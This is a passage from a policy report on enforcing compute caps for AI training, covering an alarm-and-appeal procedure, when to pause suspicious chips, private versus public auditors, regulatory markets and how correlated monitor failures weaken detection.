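Suppose that on one day in March the operator's log lists 4,000 of the site's 20,000 chips as idle, but the power reading is close to 14 megawatts, as if all of them were working. The alarm could proceed as follows:

1. **Flag, day 0.** The monitoring program records the discrepancy, adds a hash of the alarm to the public log and stops anyone from deleting that day's records. It cannot impose a penalty.
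2. **Explanation, days 1 to 5.** An audit firm chosen by the regulator sends the readings to the operator and asks for an explanation. The operator says that an engineer restarted a customer's inference job after a crash and forgot to log it.
3. **Re-check, days 6 to 15.** The firm compares the explanation with the network records and re-executes random parts of the job. Agency technicians test the meter with separate equipment.
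4. **Ruling, days 16 to 25.** A panel whose members did not collect the evidence sends the operator a draft and then rules. The operator can correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits, and the panel records every change it makes in response.
5. **Penalty, from day 26.** If the panel finds a violation, a separate enforcement office imposes the penalty set by law.
6. **Appeal, within 30 days of the ruling.** The operator can take the case to a court, which sees the original data and the software's known defects. If the panel clears the operator, the inspector general can ask for a review.

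Most alarms should end at the second or third step, since the earlier base-rate example suggests that only about one in a hundred initial alarms may be real. The public log would contain hashes rather than the operator's name, so a faulty meter would not expose an innocent operator to public suspicion.

### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Suppose re-execution confirms the operator's explanation for 3,000 of the 4,000 chips, but a network tap failed for three days and left no records for the other 1,000. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to findings like this.

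The mildest response is to ask for clarification. Arms control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts for this, so that governments can settle technical questions before they become accusations. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the monitor can check more of the suspicious site's work, interview more of its staff and recount its chips. The cost and disruption of these checks give operators a reason to keep good records.

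The next response is to examine information that is normally off limits. A test that usually reports only "pass" or "fail" could give more detail, and more people could examine the operator's declarations. Baker and colleagues would start with relevant employees of the operator, who may already have access, and let the monitor's own staff read the code only later. In an extreme case, the monitor could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

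They also suggest partial penalties, to deter operators from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. Fining an operator for each unexplained reading would be unfair, because a laboratory with unusual software could pay repeatedly without doing anything wrong. A running total of unexplained chip-hours would be fairer. The 1,000 chips could have supplied 72,000 chip-hours in three days, or about 0.1% of what a run of 10^26 FLOP requires. The panel could close the case as unresolved and add that amount to the operator's total. If the total approached a limit announced in advance, the operator would face more inspections or have to pay a deposit.

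### Waiting or acting too soon

A pause is worth its cost, on average, when

q × H > (1 − q) × C

- q is the probability that the violation is real.
- H is the harm that a pause would prevent.
- C is the cost of the pause to an honest operator.

Shutting the whole site for 30 days would cost about $29 million in lost rental income, while pausing only the 4,000 suspicious chips would cost about $5.8 million. If the first alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the smaller pause makes sense only if it would prevent at least $570 million of harm. If a second, unrelated test raises the probability to 50%, that threshold falls to $5.8 million.

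H includes only the harm that would occur during the investigation. The 4,000 chips would need nearly two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so if they had just started, a 25-day investigation would let them complete only about 3.5% of the run. If they had started almost two years ago, the same delay could let the operator finish. All 20,000 chips would need about 145 days, so they could complete more than a sixth of a run in 25 days. The investigators should therefore check old records early to estimate how much work the chips could already have done.

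In urgent cases, the law could let the panel order the operator to pause the suspicious chips for up to seven days, and require a judge's approval for a longer pause. The operator could first save its work under supervision, so that a false alarm would not destroy months of legitimate training.

### Limits on the monitor's own powers

Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A law could apply only above a minimum scale, as their scheme does, and forbid the monitor from using its data for unrelated purposes, such as tax investigations. Without such limits, an agency might gradually start using a system built for a few large training runs to monitor small companies and universities.

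The hardest limit to set is how long operators must keep customers' data, because re-execution requires the original prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping it for perhaps a few days if no discrepancy appears. Large customers could store their own records. Small customers could be exempt, with identity checks on a sample of them to confirm that they are small. The monitor could also use hashes to select a small random sample of data for the operator to keep.

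The reason to delete the data is privacy rather than cost, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing. But once the operator deletes the prompts, no one can re-examine them with a better test developed later. A reasonable compromise is to delete prompts quickly but keep hashes, power readings and training checkpoints for several years. An alarm would suspend deletion of the relevant records until any appeal was over.

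The monitor should also publish hashes of its file-access records in the append-only log, so that nobody can alter the records undetected. An inspector general could then compare the records with open investigations and ask why an official had looked at a company that nobody suspected.

Findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit conclusions lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A certificate for the 20,000-chip site should therefore expire if the operator adds chips or rewires the network, even if the next audit is months away.

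The monitor's more intrusive powers need expiry dates too, so that legislators have to decide whether the evidence still justifies them. The US government used a provision of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that practice in 2015 and let the provision itself lapse in 2020. For compute, the power to read code or prompts could expire after three years, while the duty to report chip-hours stayed in force. If the whole law expired, an operator could delay a forbidden run until nobody had the right to check.

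## How can automated systems, private firms and agencies be combined?

Most high-risk industries already share monitoring between public and private bodies. Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in who does what across nine cases, eight from the United States and one (large online platforms) from the European Union. They wrote mainly about tests of AI models, but their reasoning can also help divide up compute monitoring.

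### How nine industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues rated each industry high, medium or low on several factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality:

- Potential harm to outsiders, based on a British government register of national risks.
- Uncertainty about the risk, based on the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still under development.
- The cost of verification, based on how invasive the tests are.
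- The sensitivity of the information, based on government rules about who may see it.

They also measured market concentration, or how far a few large companies dominate each market. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. Public bodies were most involved in cybersecurity at nuclear plants, where an accident could be catastrophic, the security details are restricted and a few companies run the plants. Government staff and plant staff both collect evidence there, but only public bodies judge it.

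The power grid and medical software are exceptions to this pattern. A grid failure could also be catastrophic, and grid audits involve highly sensitive information, yet the public regulator mainly helps develop the standards, perhaps because these audits are cheaper to carry out. Public bodies do much of the auditing of medical software, although few restrictions apply to the information.

Stein and colleagues assumed that auditing works well when the auditor's strengths suit the conditions of the industry, but they did not measure how well these arrangements worked. Their ranking therefore describes what governments chose, often for reasons of political history, and a government that copied the pattern might repeat any mistakes those governments made.

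### Three steps for compute

Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into a three-step decision:

1. How critical is the audit? If it is highly critical, a public body or a specialist appointed by one should do it. Auditors chosen by the company are suitable only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. Who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently? A large number of audits that involve little sensitive information favours private firms.
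3. Which auditors have the characteristics that the first two answers call for?

For AI models, the paper recommends that public bodies carry out safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit companies' governance and much of their security. The paper mentions compute audits only in passing, so what follows applies its reasoning to them rather than reporting its findings.

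Criticality depends first on the rule and is higher for a cap than for a reporting duty. Under a cap, the potential harm from a missed violation is high for every check, but the other factors vary from check to check. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Check under a compute cap | Cost | Sensitivity | Volume | Suitable monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading meters and counting chips | Low | Fairly low | Every site, all year | Sensors, with private firms to inspect them |
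| Comparing logs with chip-hours | Medium | Medium | Every site, each quarter | Private firms that the agency appoints |
| Re-executing declared work | High | High | Random samples | Government staff or specialists they appoint |
| Finding undeclared sites | High | High | A few cases | Government agencies |

An agency might not do everything itself because its capacity is limited. If private firms made the quarterly visits, an agency that could make only 75 visits a year, as in the earlier example, could repeat 40 of the firms' visits as a check and use the other 35 for suspicious sites.

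Stein and colleagues classify auditors by who employs or appoints them, which makes machines hard to place in the third step. A power meter resembles an internal auditor if the operator owns and calibrates it, but is closer to a public auditor if the agency installs it, seals it and receives the readings directly. A proposal for automated monitoring therefore needs to specify who controls the equipment.

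The division of work can change over time. In several industries, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies learned from continued access to information, which helped them write more standardised guidelines and eventually leave more of the auditing to private firms. A compute agency could similarly re-execute work itself for a few years, then hand over the routine parts. Delegating first would be riskier because an agency that has never done the auditing may not recognise when it is done badly, which would matter in cases like the 737 MAX.

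Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body heavily involved in auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They calculated the number of auditing staff per billion dollars of revenue in other industries, then applied those ratios to a US generative AI market of $25 billion. The aviation ratio of about 29 would mean about 720 staff for AI, and the medical device ratio of about 6.5 would mean about 160. Revenue is a poor guide to compute monitoring, since the workload depends more on the number of sites and chips. But two resident inspectors at each of 100 sites would also come to 200 people, plus the staff who analyse the data.

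This reasoning is hard to apply to a treaty. Stein and colleagues studied civilian audits within a single jurisdiction and assumed that private companies would develop advanced AI. Under those conditions, a public body can be independent of the company it audits, but no national agency is independent in a dispute between states.

### A market for private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private firms a larger role. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such firms might oversee. They had already outlined the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It works as follows:

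1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires each company to hire a licensed regulator, but the company can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government tests the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Besides auditing, these firms could write detailed requirements and, with the government's authorisation, fine the companies that hired them. Hadfield and Clark think legislatures lack the technical skill to write such requirements, while industry standards bodies are not accountable to voters. A market could attract money and engineers to develop new monitoring technology. It could also simplify the job of the government, which might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

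The government might require a private regulator to detect at least 90% of hidden training runs above the cap. One firm could invest in network taps and another in better analysis of power readings. But hidden runs are harder to count than car accidents, so when a regulator reports no violations, it may have deterred them or failed to find them.

The government would therefore have to plant violations. The covert test described earlier, with 30 planted jobs, would suit a 90% target and cost about $14 million to run on five regulators.

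### Would companies choose the most lenient regulator?

An operator that wanted to hide a run would look for the regulator least likely to find it. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that licensed regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the government sets the quality standard they must all meet.

This answer is only partly convincing. Suppose a licence allows private regulators to miss up to 10% of violations, and five regulators miss between 2% and 10%. A dishonest operator will prefer the one that misses 10%. Honest operators will tend to choose the cheapest, which may well be the same one, because thorough checks cost money. The stricter regulators then have to lower their standards or lose customers. Over time, the government can expect little more than the minimum standard it enforces, and it may get much less if its tests can't distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 30%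 one.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and that the system would fail if governments were unwilling to supervise it. They cite credit-rating agencies as one warning. These private firms judged the safety of investments before the 2008 financial crisis, but the law shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally oversaw them.

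Hadfield and Clark hope that regulators would expose rivals that cut corners. This requires enough customers to support several regulators, and they say a market with two or three AI companies probably could not do so. A compute rule could reduce corner-cutting by keeping the licences but assigning regulators to AI companies at random, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors. Regulators could still compete for licences, but they would have less reason to lower their prices.

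How the government pays regulators also affects how thoroughly they monitor companies. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model a market in which AI companies can move faster by neglecting safety. Private regulators choose between expensive, effective monitoring and cheap monitoring that catches nothing. The companies see this choice before deciding how safely to behave.

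Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators only a bounty for each unsafe company they catch makes the market unstable. Effective monitoring deters companies from taking risks, so the regulators stop earning bounties. The regulators then have a reason to monitor less, and companies can take risks again. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator unless the government finds that it missed a violation it should have caught.

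Suppose effective monitoring costs a firm an extra $2 million a year and the bounty is $10 million per hidden run. If the monitoring deters every operator, the firm earns no bounties and loses $2 million. Now suppose the government pays the firm $3 million a year but withholds the money if the firm misses a planted run. A firm that cut its monitoring would save $2 million but lose $3 million if the government tested it every year. With a 50% chance of a test each year, it would lose only $1.5 million on average, so it would make more money by cutting its monitoring.

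The model does not test the objection about lenient regulators, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose their regulator. It also has no term for bribes. A bounty for reporting an operator could still make bribery more expensive, as in the earlier collusion example, but this result suggests that a monitor shouldn't depend on bounties for most of its income.

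### Half a market in California

California's SB 813 creates part of a regulatory market. The state designates verifiers, but it neither requires anyone to hire one nor specifies the outcomes that a verifier must achieve.

Earlier drafts of the bill went further. A July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a seven-member commission that would have published minimum standards for complying with state law, as well as more advanced standards requiring AI systems to achieve "demonstrable outcomes" on safety and security. Technology trade associations opposed the bill.

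The final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, gives the work to an existing state agency, which will set criteria for the verifiers. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers have useful knowledge, though their employers may prefer criteria that are easy to meet. California has neither compulsory assessments nor fixed outcomes, the two features that Hadfield and Clark rely on most to prevent leniency.

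### Licences that cross borders

Hadfield and Clark also think regulatory markets could reduce the need for countries to agree on detailed rules. Each government would license only the regulators whose methods it trusted. In their example, a facial-recognition company gains access to the markets of Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates by hiring one regulator licensed in all three.

This suits a country that wants to protect its own citizens from a foreign product. But under a compute treaty, each government needs to believe what a monitor reports from inside the other country. The United States and China might not find a firm that both were willing to license.

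### How much does a third monitor help?

Suppose tracking software from the chip maker, a private audit firm and government inspectors all monitor the 20,000-chip site, and each misses 20% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases all three miss the violation for a shared reason, such as relying on the same falsified log. In the other 95%, each still misses 20% independently.

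- Missed because of the shared cause: 5%
- Missed for separate reasons: 95% × 0.8% = 0.76%
- Total missed: about 5.8%

The shared cause accounts for most of the misses. A fourth monitor with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 5.2%, and adding more like it could never bring the total below 5%. Halving the misses from the shared cause would reduce the total to about 3.3%. A regulator would therefore gain more by giving one existing monitor its own source of data than by hiring another that reads the same log.

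Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the shared cause occurs at random. An operator that discovers a weakness common to all three monitors can exploit it, and they might then miss nearly all of its violations. The monitors may also become less careful if each expects the others to catch what it misses. If this raised their individual miss rates from 20% to 40%, they would together miss 6.4% of violations even without a shared cause.

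More monitors can also produce more false alarms. The next table assumes that the monitors' errors are unrelated, that each monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate, and that 1,000 sites are checked daily, as in the earlier example.

| When does the agency act? | Violations missed | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| A single monitor raises an alarm | 20% | 3,650 |
| Any one of three raises an alarm | 0.8% | About 10,800 |
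| At least two of three raise an alarm | 10.4% | About 109 |
| All three raise an alarm | 48.8% | Fewer than one |

An agency could request an explanation after one alarm, since that takes little effort, but require two alarms before an inspection. The three inspection teams would need about a year and a half to follow up 109 false alarms, so even the two-alarm rule would strain a small agency.

### Who else depends on the same chip maker?

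Monitors that look independent on an organisation chart may rely on the same company, data or source of money. Four shared causes are especially likely in compute monitoring:

| Shared cause | How it could blind several monitors | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One chip supplier | A flaw could affect signed logs, location tracking and the chips used for re-execution | Meters and re-execution hardware from other makers |
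| One data feed | The software, audit firm and agency could all analyse the same false log | Separate power and network records, sent directly to different monitors |
| One funder | Auditors and standards bodies could all depend on fees from AI companies | Pooled fees, with the budget set several years ahead |
| One government | It could pressure its agency, revoke a firm's licence and give orders to a chip maker | Courts and legislative oversight at home; foreign or international monitors under a treaty |

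If the agency collects all the fees and assigns all the auditors, private firms depend on the agency instead of on operators. This helps if the main danger is an operator hiding a run, but it helps much less if the government wants to protect a favoured company. This second risk is a reason to let auditors send their findings to a legislature or court as well.

A regulator could look for shared causes of failure by listing what each monitor needs to work, including chips, software, data, money and legal permission. It could then remove one item at a time and count how many monitors would stop working. It should run this test even on the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, because their scheme depends on a cheat having to defeat each one.

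### Dividing the tasks

Under a domestic rule, a public body should still choose the method, even if private engineers write most of the technical detail. How many unexplained chip-hours to tolerate depends partly on how much risk the public will accept, and Hadfield and Clark's argument about accountability applies directly to that decision. Automated systems and private firms can take on more of the data collection, provided that they don't all rely on the same log or supplier.

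Under a treaty, the states would have to agree on the method and examine one another's equipment. A new inspectorate, such as the one the Uppsala researchers propose, could judge the evidence, or each state could use its own experts. The states would still be responsible for enforcement.

| Task | Rule | Plausible holders | Main failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the method | Domestic | Agency with technical advisers | Companies obtain generous tolerances | Public drafts; advisers from outside the industry |
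| Setting the method | Treaty | Joint technical commission | A state insists on high alarm thresholds | Agreed test cases and regular revisions |
| Collecting data | Domestic | Sensors, cloud providers, audit firms that the agency assigns | One false log misleads every monitor | Separate data feeds and repeat measurements |
| Collecting data | Treaty | Equipment that both sides have examined, inspectors, satellites | Spying devices or undeclared sites | Random dismantling of devices; challenge inspections |
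| Judging | Domestic | Panel that did not collect the evidence | It treats a software alarm as proof | A second, unrelated test and the right to appeal |
| Judging | Treaty | International inspectorate or each side's experts | Members put pressure on the judges or reject their findings | Secure funding, protected terms and shared access to the evidence |
| Enforcing | Domestic | Separate government office and courts | Favouritism or fear of a costly shutdown | Penalties in law and deadlines for action |
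| Enforcing | Treaty | Member states | A powerful state ignores the finding | Penalties agreed in advance; loss of reciprocal access |
| Checking the monitor | Domestic | Inspector general, legislature, covert testers | The agency ignores or buries the results | Direct reports to legislators and protection from dismissal |
| Checking the monitor | Treaty | Review team from several members | Members shield inspectors who favour them | Planted violations and records open to all members |
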